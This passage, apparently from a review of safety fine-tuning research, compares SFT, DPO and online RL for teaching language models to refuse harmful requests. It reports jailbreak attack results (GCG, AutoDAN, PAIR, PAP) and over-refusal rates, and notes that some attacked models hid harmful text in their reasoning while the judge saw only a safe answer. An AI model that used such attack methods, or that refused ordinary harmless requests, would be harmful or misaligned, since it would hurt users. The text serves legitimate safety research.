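An answer whose worst score is 0.05 earns the full reward of 1, and one whose worst score is 0.4 earns 0.6. Any text without harmful content earns as much as a refusal, even if it answers a different question. For a harmless prompt, a general preference model scores how well the answer does the task, and a logistic function maps this score to between 0 and 1. In the reasoning arm, a response that doesn't mark where its reasoning begins and ends gets zero on either kind of prompt.

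Each run used 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and the other half came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The harmful pool included 800 prompts the team found by attacking the shared SFT checkpoint, so the training covered known weaknesses in that model.

For the test, Kim and colleagues used the 400 harmful requests of the HarmBench benchmark and four attacks:

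- GCG uses the model's gradients to search for text to add to the request.
- AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts over many rounds.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after reading the target's answers.
- PAP rewords the request as an attempt at persuasion.

Every attack except PAP ran a separate search against each model. HarmBench's classifier scored the responses. A separate moderation service supplied the RL reward, so the RL models had not trained against the classifier that scored them. The team measured compliance by counting how many of XSTest's harmless questions each model answered.

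TARS had the best trade-off between safety and compliance, averaged over the four attacks. GRPO without reasoning also did better than SFT with reasoning, so reasoning cannot explain the whole advantage. The experiment did not include SFT without reasoning, which would have completed the comparison.

With a larger share of harmful prompts in training, the GRPO models became safer but refused harmless questions more often, while the SFT and DPO models hardly became safer at all. Kim and colleagues found that SFT overfitted to prompts like those in training and generalized poorly to others.

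The results also varied by attack. For the models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the paper reports how often each response closed its reasoning properly and how safe it was when it did. Converted to ASR, the figures are:

| | GRPO with reasoning | SFT with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GCG: responses that closed their reasoning | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| GCG: ASR among those responses | 7.2% | 17.3% |
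| GCG: ASR among the other responses | 16.2% | 21.1% |
| PAIR: responses that closed their reasoning | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| PAIR: ASR among responses that closed their reasoning | 5.6% | 27.0% |

Weighting the two GCG rows by how often each case occurred gives an overall ASR of about 10.0% for GRPO and 17.6% for SFT, a gap of about 7.6 percentage points. The gap under PAIR is nearly three times as large, at about 21 points.

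SFT with reasoning was safer than GRPO without reasoning under GCG, but less safe under PAIR. This is partly due to the scoring. Against the reasoning models, GCG targeted the start of the reasoning, because targeting the final answer would have taken too much compute. Some attacked models wrote a harmful answer in place of the reasoning, closed the reasoning, and then wrote a safe answer, and the judge read only the safe one. A model that doesn't reason writes only one answer, so this comparison partly measures the response format.

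### The learning rates and the teacher

The SFT and RL arms also had different targets. SFT trained the small model to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's answers, even if they were partly harmful. GRPO trained it to raise a moderation score, so it would have given a partly harmful answer a low reward.

The team tested this explanation with more SFT runs. In one set, they sampled 16 responses for each prompt and trained on the eight that scored highest on the TARS reward, which GRPO also optimized. They used two learning rates, 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. In another run, they replaced the harmful prompts with those from the initial SFT stage and doubled the training to six epochs. Neither change made the SFT models very safe. The learning rate affected the results more than the choice of responses or the extra compute.

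That last finding weakens the comparison. The main SFT and DPO arms used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the 3 × 10⁻⁵ that the team chose for the initial SFT stage before RL. The team chose that lower rate because a heavier version, at 10⁻⁴ for six epochs, narrowed the range of trade-offs that later RL could reach. None of the extra SFT runs went below 10⁻⁴, and DPO had no such extra runs. A lower rate might not have improved the SFT arm's results, since a model that changes less may also learn less about refusal. But because the learning rate mattered more than anything else tried, one would want to see results at several lower rates before concluding that SFT itself is at fault.

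The experiment is also relevant to the SFT-first view. The initial SFT stage made the model much more willing to answer harmless questions but only slightly safer, and most of the safety came from RL. However, the team deliberately kept this stage light and did not require its responses to be safe, so it could hardly have supplied most of the safety. The heavier version is more informative. It led to poorer results after RL, which Kim and colleagues attribute to less varied samples that gave RL fewer alternatives to choose between.

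### A smaller gap in reasoning models

*Beyond SFT* compares SFT with online RL on larger models, using prompts from the STAR-1 dataset for both. The SFT arm trained on STAR-1's written reasoning and refusals. The RL arm used only the prompts, and a general reward model scored the responses it generated. Its algorithm was REINFORCE++, which, like GRPO, does not use PPO's value network. A third arm used contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), a form of preference training, on another safety dataset, R2D-R1.

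The tests were AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions whose answers a reward model scores from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench, which reports the share of risky requests that the model refuses. Higher is safer on both:

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AttaQ / AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ / AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 / 0.26 | 0.73 / 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 / 0.25 | 0.49 / 0.29 |
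| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.75 / 0.43 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.51 |
| Online RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.58 |

RL scored highest in every column, beating the next best arm by 0.02 on AttaQ and by 0.03 to 0.07 on AIR-Bench. Changing the SFT data had a much larger effect. On the DeepSeek-derived model, replacing SafeChain with STAR-1 raised the score by 0.39 on AttaQ and by 0.34 on AIR-Bench.

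AIR-Bench rewards refusal, and the evaluation didn't measure over-refusal, so some of the RL model's lead could come from general caution. The RL models' good results on mathematics are only partly reassuring, because the reasoning benchmarks contain few questions that a cautious model would refuse. The paper also lists the lack of targeted adversarial attacks as a limitation. Its results cover harmful requests in general and can't confirm that RL defends better against a search like PAIR.

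The team also made each model follow the same reasoning text and measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of its next-token predictions at words such as "wait" and "but". On harmful questions, average entropy fell from 0.24 in the original model to 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. On mathematics problems, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT and 3.00 after RL. These results suggest that RL made the model more certain than SFT did on harmful questions and changed its behavior less on mathematics, which fits the on-policy view's account of forgetting.

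### Online RL against preference training

DPO did poorly in TARS but looks much better in three other studies. The first, *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025), started both methods from Llama-3.1-8B-Uncensored, a version of Meta's model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. This fine-tuning removes most of the refusal behavior that an ordinary instruction-tuned model would have.

The GRPO arm first learned a format from 500 SFT examples. In this format, the model writes a draft, criticizes it and writes a revision. During RL, a judge model graded each draft and revision on up to 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The base reward for each was

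$$r=\min\left(s_{\mathrm{har}},\ \frac{s_{\mathrm{hlp}}+s_{\mathrm{hon}}+s_{\mathrm{har}}}{3}\right)$$

where the three scores run from −1 to 1. If an answer scores 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −0.5 for harmlessness, its average is 0.5, but its reward is −0.5. Being helpful can't compensate for being harmful. The final reward adds the two base rewards together and gives a large bonus when the revision improves on the draft.

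For DPO, Dineen and colleagues took the response of Meta's own safety-trained model as the preferred one and the uncensored model's response as the rejected one. Both methods trained on 1,600 undisguised harmful prompts. GRPO ran for 100 steps and DPO ran once for 100 and once for 800:

| Measure | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps | GRPO, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on six sets of harmful requests | 34.9% | 18.4% | 18.7% |
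| ASR on HarmBench, seven types of attack | 67.3% | 43.0% | 51.8% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 4.8% | 6.5% | 0.7% |

With equal training steps, GRPO was safer than DPO and refused fewer harmless requests. With eight times as many steps, DPO matched GRPO on the first safety measure and was about nine points better on HarmBench, but it refused about 13 of 200 harmless requests, compared with about one for GRPO.

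Every model was tested on the same attack prompts, which came from searches against Meta's safety-trained Llama. The DPO model had learned to imitate that safety-trained model, so it may have inherited the weaknesses that the searches found. This could help explain why the DPO model still had an ASR of 80.3% on AutoDAN after 800 steps, compared with 52.6% for the GRPO model.

Counting steps also understates how much computation GRPO used. Each update used 16 prompts with five samples each, which the paper's formula multiplies by the 167 questions to give 13,360 calls to the judge model per update and more than 1.3 million over the run. DPO doesn't call the judge once it has its pairs. The GRPO model also writes more text at test time, and the judge scored only the revision. Dineen and colleagues observed that harmful drafts persisted after 100 steps, so a user who could see the whole output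 might get a harmful answer that the ASR doesn't count.

The short SFT stage alone left the model largely unsafe. ASR fell from 91.2% to 80.6% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, but rose from 40.9% to 61.2% on ALERT, another such set. RL produced nearly all the safety improvement, but the SFT stage was again meant to teach a format.

In an older study, *Don't Command, Cultivate*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an SFT stage that did teach safety. They trained Llama3-8B with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either DPO or PPO. They used GPT-4o to write the SFT responses, which analyze the request step by step before answering or refusing. For the DPO pairs, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from the SFT model and paired an appropriate response with an inappropriate one. PPO used the same prompts and a reward model trained on pairs made the same way.

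This arrangement removes one difference that troubles the other comparisons, since DPO and PPO both learned from the model's own responses. DPO's came from the SFT checkpoint and PPO's came from the model as it changed. Wang and colleagues tested the models on 210 disguised harmful prompts and 210 harmless prompts written in a similar style:

| Training | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's | 23.3% | 21.0% |
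| SFT on the dataset's original responses | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| SFT on reasoned responses | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| SFT on reasoned responses, then DPO | 4.8% | 13.4% |
| SFT on reasoned responses, then PPO | 7.6% | 9.0% |

The DPO model was safer than the PPO model but over-refused more. It fulfilled about six fewer harmful prompts and refused about nine more harmless ones. Compared with the SFT model, the PPO model fulfilled about four fewer harmful prompts and refused about one fewer harmless prompt. Another random seed could plausibly produce changes of that size. Changing the SFT responses had the largest effect in the table. With the method held fixed, reasoned responses cut ASR by 12.9 percentage points and over-refusal by 16.2. This supports the data view, and also the SFT-first view, provided that the SFT stage has good safety data.

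In the third study, PPO and DPO start from a model whose SFT stage included no safety data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student workshop paper at the 2026 EACL conference, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) applied PPO, DPO, ORPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) to LLaMA-7B after ordinary instruction tuning. KTO learns from single responses labeled good or bad. All four methods used a combined set of ordinary and safety preferences. The paper also tests best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 responses and PPO's reward model picks one.

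The harmful requests came from three datasets. The models had trained on other examples from the first of them, PKU-SafeRLHF. At low sampling temperature, the shares of harmful requests that each model fulfilled were:

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| SFT, best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
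| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

DPO was safest on two datasets and PPO on the third, DataAdvisor. PPO's lead there almost disappeared at a higher temperature, with rates of 2.0% for PPO and 2.4% for DPO. The choice among offline methods mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. KTO and DPO, both offline methods, differed by 34.5 points on DataAdvisor. All the models in these tests were judged to refuse between 0% and 2.2% of harmless requests.

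Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, because false refusals rose steeply when it moved further. A looser penalty might have made the model safer but also more cautious. The tests used plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, so they don't show whether PPO and DPO would perform as similarly under attack.

The best-of-16 row shows that choosing among 16 responses from the SFT model barely helped on DataAdvisor, so either good refusals were rare among them or the reward model often failed to choose them. PPO reached 0.4% starting from the same SFT model and using the same reward model. It presumably learned to refuse on training prompts where refusals did turn up, then generalized to the DataAdvisor requests. Online RL can therefore teach a model to refuse prompts that it almost never refused at the start, provided that it gets enough practice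 on other prompts.

### When every sample gets the same score

GRPO has trouble with prompts on which the model fails every time. Take the eight samples from the first section and suppose that the model complies in all of them. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and so is the standard deviation. Software adds a small constant ε to the denominator, and each advantage becomes

$$A_i=\frac{0-0}{0+\varepsilon}=0$$

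Eight refusals also give zero advantages, as in the earlier argument that successful SFT leaves RL little to learn. GRPO therefore gets the same signal from the worst possible result, eight compliant answers, as from the best. If one of the eight answers were a refusal, it would get an advantage of +2.65 and each compliant answer would get −0.38, so one refusal is enough to give the update a direction.

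Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, write the chance of a useful group as

$$P_{\mathrm{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

where p is the probability of a safe response and G is the group size. For a group of eight, this is 57% when p is 10% but only 0.8% when p is 0.1%. Larger groups help, at a cost. When p is 1%, a group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing both kinds of response, compared with about 8% for a group of eight.

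Safety training can improve the model most on the prompts with the lowest p, and offline methods can still learn from these prompts. SFT on a written refusal has a high loss when the model finds that refusal improbable, so it updates the model strongly on the prompts where GRPO gets no training signal. DPO can use a refusal from another model as the preferred response, but it has a similar problem to GRPO if it relies on the model's own samples. Wang and colleagues dropped a significant portion of their prompts because 16 samples did not yield both an acceptable and an unacceptable response.

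The TARS reward is graded, so eight harmful answers can get different moderation scores rather than tie, and GRPO will favor the least harmful. This may lead toward a safe response through a series of small improvements, or it may only produce milder harmful answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that an unsafe response can receive a positive advantage just because the others in its group are worse.

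In their preliminary runs with a reward of 0 or 1, half of the groups of eight contained only unsafe responses. On difficult prompts, the unsafe responses also grew more varied during training. The paper traces this to an entropy bonus, an optional term that rewards variety in the model's output. When all the advantages are zero, only this bonus and the KL penalty still act on the prompt. If the reachable responses are all unsafe, the best policy under those two terms is

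$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

where λ_KL and λ_H are the weights of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Suppose a model gives one kind of harmful answer 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time. With equal weights, α is 0.5, and the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 rescale to 75% and 25%. The model now has more ways of complying and is no safer. Without an entropy bonus, α is 1 and this flattening doesn't occur, though the advantages are still zero.

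Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose Beacon, which keeps only the responses with the largest differences in advantage to concentrate training on clear contrasts. It also adds an SFT loss on a safe reference response for each harmful prompt, so that training has a target even when all the samples fail. To limit over-refusal, it rewards responses to harmful and harmless prompts differently and applies the KL penalty only on harmless prompts.

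They tested Beacon on two Qwen3 models and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The paper's summary score averages over-refusal together with harmful responses, which hides the trade-off between them. The table below separates the two. In each cell, the first figure is the average rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the second is over-refusal on XSTest, both in percent:

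| Model | Before training | SFT on STAR-1 | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 / 0.8 | 24.9 / 6.8 | 33.0 / 0.8 | 1.9 / 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 0.4 | 18.3 / 6.8 | 20.0 / 2.0 | 2.1 / 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 / 1.2 | 49.9 / 2.4 | 30.8 / 6.4 | 21.5 / 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 12.0 | 13.0 / 25.6 | 8.2 / 0.4 |

Plain GRPO made Qwen3-4B less safe on average. The model improved on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but its rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. GRPO did much better than STAR-1 on the 7B distilled model and about equally well on the 8B one. The 8B model trained with GRPO also refused a quarter of XSTest's harmless questions. The ranking of SFT and online RL therefore depended on the model.

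These results differ from those of *Beyond SFT*, which tested two of the same models and found that RL outperformed STAR-1 on both, by similar margins on AIR-Bench. Here, GRPO is far safer than STAR-1 on the 7B distilled model but slightly less safe on Qwen3-8B, where it refuses fewer harmless questions. The two papers used different RL algorithms, rewards and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement. The disagreement shows that the margin between SFT and RL in one paper is a poor guide to the margin in another.

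Beacon was safest on all four models and kept over-refusal at or below 1.2%. This is good evidence for the recipe, but it doesn't show that online RL beats SFT, because Beacon adds SFT where RL fails. The comparison also has no DPO arm.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *CHASE*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist prompts written by another model, which had learned through RL to disguise harmful requests. Half of the roughly 1,600 training prompts were plain harmful requests that Llama already refused, and the other half were disguised versions that it had complied with. As a result, most groups of answers were almost all refusals or almost all compliant.

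Their reward gives 0 for compliance and at least 0.55 for any refusal. A quality score Q, also between 0 and 1, then adds up to 0.45:

$$r=0.55+0.45\,Q$$

GRPO can still learn from differences in quality when the model always refuses, but not when it always complies, because every reward is then 0. Even so, GRPO raised the refusal rate on the disguised prompts from 0% to 48%. Despite the measured rate of 0%, the model may have occasionally refused when sampled several times, and refusals learned on one disguise may have carried over to another.

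GRPO produced refusals that the original model did not, and SFT then made them consistent. For SFT, the researchers sampled many responses from the GRPO model at high temperature, kept the best refusal for each disguised prompt and trained on it. For prompts that still produced no refusal, another model wrote one. The team also mixed in ordinary requests with helpful answers to limit over-refusal.

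Across five attacks that the training had not used, the finished model's average StrongREJECT score fell by 43.2%. This score measures how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, so it differs from ASR. It fell less against PAIR, by 20% to 28%, and rose slightly on one test that translated requests into less common languages. The model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50, and it refused more of XSTest's harmless questions.

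Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the broad protection to the variety of disguises in the training prompts. In their ablation, an otherwise identical model trained on a single family of attacks did not generalize in the same way. This result is evidence for the data view from a pipeline that uses online RL.

### Which view the jailbreak results favor

The results weakly support the on-policy view. Online RL usually beat the SFT model it was compared with, and in TARS it did so even without reasoning. But the clearest wins came against SFT that used a high learning rate or another model's responses. In Wang and colleagues' study, which compared RL with DPO on the model's own samples, the two methods differed mainly in how cautious they made the model. If fresh sampling were the main source of jailbreak resistance, PPO should have had a clearer advantage in that experiment, although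 210 prompts of each kind could be too few to detect a modest one.

These tests count against only the simplest form of the SFT-first view. RL improved safety a great deal in TARS and *QA-LIGN*, where the SFT stage taught mostly format, and in Janiak and colleagues' study, where the SFT stage had no safety data. Wang and colleagues' SFT stage included carefully reasoned refusals and left an ASR below 10%, which PPO reduced by about two percentage points. How much a later stage can add evidently depends on what the SFT stage contained.

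The data view predicts this dependence, and it has the best support here, though that support is moderate. In Wang and colleagues' study, changing the SFT responses moved ASR far more than adding PPO did. In *Beyond SFT*, replacing SafeChain with STAR-1 moved the safety scores more than replacing SFT on STAR-1 with RL did. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested SFT on SafeChain, and on three of their four models the gap between SafeChain and STAR-1 was larger than the gap between STAR-1 and plain GRPO. On the fourth, the 7B distilled model, the average rate of harmful responses differed by less than one percentage point between the two datasets, while GRPO's rate was 19 points below STAR-1's.

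The extra SFT runs in TARS are also hard to explain under the data view, because selecting responses by the RL reward did not help. Repeating those runs at lower learning rates, with refusals sampled from the small model itself, would show whether better-matched data can close the gap.

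## Supervised against preference training: refusing harmful and harmless requests

An SFT model that complies with fewer harmful requests than a DPO model may be better at recognizing them, or it may just refuse more requests of every kind. Both occur in the studies that compare SFT and DPO most directly, and which one dominates seems to depend largely on how much harmless data the experimenter mixes in with the refusals. DPO usually changes the model less, and in one case its training score improved while the model kept complying with every harmful request.

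### Telling requests apart or refusing more of them

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate discrimination from caution. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusal. A refused harmful request counts as a hit and a refused harmless one as a false alarm. If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

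The function z turns a rate into a position on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A higher d′ means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means it is more inclined to refuse any request, harmful or harmless.

Take two models, and assume that each refuses every harmful request it does not fulfill:

| Model | ASR | Over-refusal | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
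| A | 10% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| B | 2% | 30.5% | 2.56 | −0.77 |

Model B's ASR is a fifth of Model A's, but B is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, B would fulfill 80 fewer harmful requests than A and refuse about 20,300 more harmless ones. Some developers would accept that tradeoff, but it isn't evidence that B's training method is better. A model with B's ASR and A's over-refusal rate would be a real improvement, with a d′ of 3.34.

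Kim and colleagues' trade-off curves for TARS make the same separation without assuming normal distributions. Most studies report only one or two models per method, too few to draw such a curve, so d′ serves as a rough substitute.

### SFT and DPO on equal amounts of data

*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) compared SFT and DPO as part of a study of jailbreaks that misspell or break up words. These changes split a dangerous word into unfamiliar tokens, so the model may fail to refuse. The team started from instruction-tuned models and trained a small set of added weights. Half of the training prompts were harmful, and the team altered half of those as the attack does. SFT trained each model to imitate written refusals, and DPO trained it to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer that the attack had drawn from that same model.

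The test tried up to 200 altered versions of each of 200 HarmBench requests, and it counted partly harmful answers as successes. XSTest supplied 250 harmless questions. With 1,000 training examples, the results were:

| Model | Before, ASR / over-refusal | DPO | SFT | d′ before / DPO / SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% / 7.2% | 35.5% / 7.2% | 6.0% / 66.8% | 1.79 / 1.83 / 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% / 11.2% | 28.0% / 10.8% | 30.5% / 30.4% | 1.60 / 1.82 / 1.02 |
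| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% / 4.4% | 11.0% / 3.6% | 8.5% / 32.4% | 3.11 / 3.03 / 1.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5% / 8.0% | 11.0% / 8.0% | 7.5% / 13.6% | 2.78 / 2.63 / 2.54 |

The d′ values are calculated from the two rates, which again count every unfulfilled request as a refusal. They are useful only for comparisons within a row, because the harmful requests went through a search and the harmless ones did not.

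After SFT, the models refused between 13.6% and 66.8% of harmless questions, compared with 3.6% to 10.8% after DPO. The paper states that SFT had the lower ASR on all four models, but in its own results DPO's ASR was 2.5 points lower on Mistral. Li and colleagues also found that changing the judge could shift a model's ASR by up to 18 points, and they advise against relying on differences of less than ten. Only Llama's ASR gap meets that threshold, and Llama refused two thirds of the harmless questions after SFT. On every model, d′ was lower after SFT than before, so the extra refusals look more like general caution than a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

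DPO's low over-refusal is less impressive given that DPO changed the models little. A low learning rate does not seem to be the reason, at least on Llama, where ASR stayed between 34.0% and 44.5% even at learning rates up to twenty times higher.

SFT does not have to cause this much over-refusal either. When trained on 200 examples instead of 1,000, the Llama SFT model had an ASR of 29.5% and an over-refusal rate of 8.4%. That gives a d′ of 1.92, slightly above DPO's 1.83, though the difference is well within the uncertainty from the judge.

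A second probe measured how often inserting spaces into a request tipped the model's first token from leaning toward refusal to leaning toward agreement. On the original Llama, this worked for 65.3% of the harmful requests it had leaned toward refusing and 68.4% of the harmless ones. After SFT on 1,000 examples, the rates were 10.0% and 0%, so SFT had made refusals harder to dislodge whether or not they were justified. DPO changed neither rate by more than about eight points. Qwen3 was a partial exception for SFT: its rate fell from 78.7% to 55.1% on harmful requests but stayed about the same on harmless ones. With only 50 prompts of each kind, that result is suggestive at best.

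Fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone also makes models refuse more harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), it cut an 8-billion-parameter model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, but refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests this happens because a model that learns to refuse a wider range of requests also starts refusing harmless ones that share surface words with harmful ones.

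### Five models in Arabic

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, varied the share of refusals in the SFT data. They first trained five instruction-tuned models on refusals alone. After ten steps (320 examples), three refused at least 96% of harmless prompts. The other two, both Qwen models, refused more than 80% by step 30.

The team then mixed in helpful answers to harmless prompts. For each model, they chose the run with the fewest false refusals among those that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. Refusals made up only 5% of the training examples in four of the chosen runs and 20% in the run chosen for Fanar.

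DPO followed, on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. The harmful pairs preferred a refusal to a harmful answer, and the harmless pairs preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. The table gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused:

| Model | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | d′ at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% | 1.95 / 2.40 / 2.16 |
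| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8% / 74.7% | 14.0% / 90.0% | 29.7% / 97.5% (estimate) | 1.23 / 2.36 / – |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% | 2.08 / 2.23 / 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% | 1.87 / 2.21 / 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% | 1.91 / 2.33 / 2.35 |

Only Fanar's two DPO figures are estimates. The team could not run a comparable test for that model, so they took its measured results of 30.1% and 97.2% after training on another set of preference pairs, and added the median difference between the two sets on the other four models. That other set paired two helpful answers to each harmless prompt, so it did not directly train the model to avoid false refusals.

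SFT raised d′ on all five models, whereas it lowered d′ in the tokenization study. A likely reason is the lower share of refusals in the data. The models also had more room to improve, since they began by refusing only 70% to 86% of plainly worded harmful prompts in Arabic. The team also chose the best of several SFT runs based on the same prompts used in the table, which helped SFT's results.

DPO did not clearly improve discrimination on any of the four models with measured results. It made Llama more cautious and Qwen2.5-7B less cautious, but left d′ almost unchanged on both. On ALLaM and Qwen2.5-3B, d′ fell. DPO also does not always keep over-refusal low, since one Llama run with the other set of pairs refused 74.8% of harmless prompts. That run nominally differed from its neighbors only in the order of the data files.

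These are refusal rates, and a response that doesn't refuse isn't always harmful. In an audit, human annotators found 44 responses to harmful prompts that did not effectively refuse. They judged 25 of them to be harmful and the rest to be mixed, confused or safe redirections.

### Fewer false refusals in Hausa

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse in Hausa. They used either 3,000 examples that people had corrected after machine translation or those plus 7,000 uncorrected ones. Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and scored the language of the refusals from 0 to 1:

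| Training | False refusals | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's | 9.6% | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.023 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.036 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model how to refuse fluently and DPO taught it when to refuse. A simpler reading is that DPO undid most of what SFT had taught, because both DPO models are close to the original model on every measure. In the published samples, they also make the same kinds of mistakes as the original, such as answering a Hausa question in Chinese.

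All five models, including the original, scored a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts. The judge's rubric treated any harmless response as safe, so incoherent text counted as a refusal. Several sample DPO answers never decline the request.

The false-refusal figures also conflict with the paper's helpfulness scores. The paper sorts answers to harmless prompts into helpful, partial and refused, and counts a partial answer as half helpful. If a model refused only 11.0% of these prompts and at least partly answered the rest, its helpfulness score would be at least 44.5%, but the paper reports 25.5% and 23.5% for the two DPO models. The two measures can't both be right as defined, so this study is weak evidence that DPO improves the precision of refusals.

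### How a DPO margin can rise without any refusals

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three failed attempts to teach small Brazilian Portuguese models to refuse harmful requests with DPO. The first used preference pairs from an existing dataset, the second used the model's own harmful answers as the rejected responses, and the third used about 28,400 third-party pairs on a newer model.

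The paper gives the training margin only for the second attempt. In the longer of its two runs, with β at 0.1, the average margin reached 1.03, and nearly every training pair was correctly ordered by DPO's measure. The model still refused none of 16 new harmful prompts, and its answers to the training prompts did not change either.

The DPO loss allows this because it measures change from the reference model. In the notation of the first section, the margin is

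$$m=\beta\,\big(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

At β = 0.1, a margin of 1.03 means that the two changes in log-probability differ by 10.3. The preferred refusals contributed 0.85 of the margin, so their log-probability rose by 8.5 on average, while that of the compliant answers fell by 1.8. The refusals became roughly e^8.5, or 4,900, times as likely. That can still be too little. Suppose the starting log-probabilities for one pair were −40 and −25:

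| Response | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −40 | −31.5 | +8.5 |
| Compliant answer | −25 | −26.8 | −1.8 |

DPO counts this pair as correct, because the refusal gained on the compliant answer. But the compliant answer is still e^4.7, or about 110, times as likely. The order reverses only when

$$m>\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}$$

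which is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 here. The loss on the pair would have to fall below 0.20, and a margin of 1.03 corresponds to a loss of 0.31. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general point that the more strongly the reference model favors the rejected response, the closer to zero the loss must get before the order changes.

Even a reversed order would not guarantee a refusal, because the model writes one token at a time. If the refusal's first token began at a probability of 0.1% and gained 2 of the 8.5 units, it would reach only 0.74%. The other 6.5 units would go to later tokens, which the model reaches only after it has started to refuse. Menezes and colleagues explain their result this way. The loss also lowers the probability of only the compliant answer in each pair, and the model has many other ways to comply.

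SFT has no reference model to measure progress against. Its loss on a first token with a probability of 0.1% is 6.9, and it stays high until that token becomes likely. In the Manacá project, SFT on refusals mixed with helpful answers and general data raised the share of safe responses to 218 harmful prompts from about 1–3% to 97.2%. The trained model also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless prompts. The comparison with DPO was not matched, because the first two DPO attempts used an older model and all three used different data from the SFT runs. The DPO results show that a rising DPO margin isn't reliable evidence of refusal, but more DPO training or better preference pairs might have worked.

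### What the SFT mixture and the DPO pairs change

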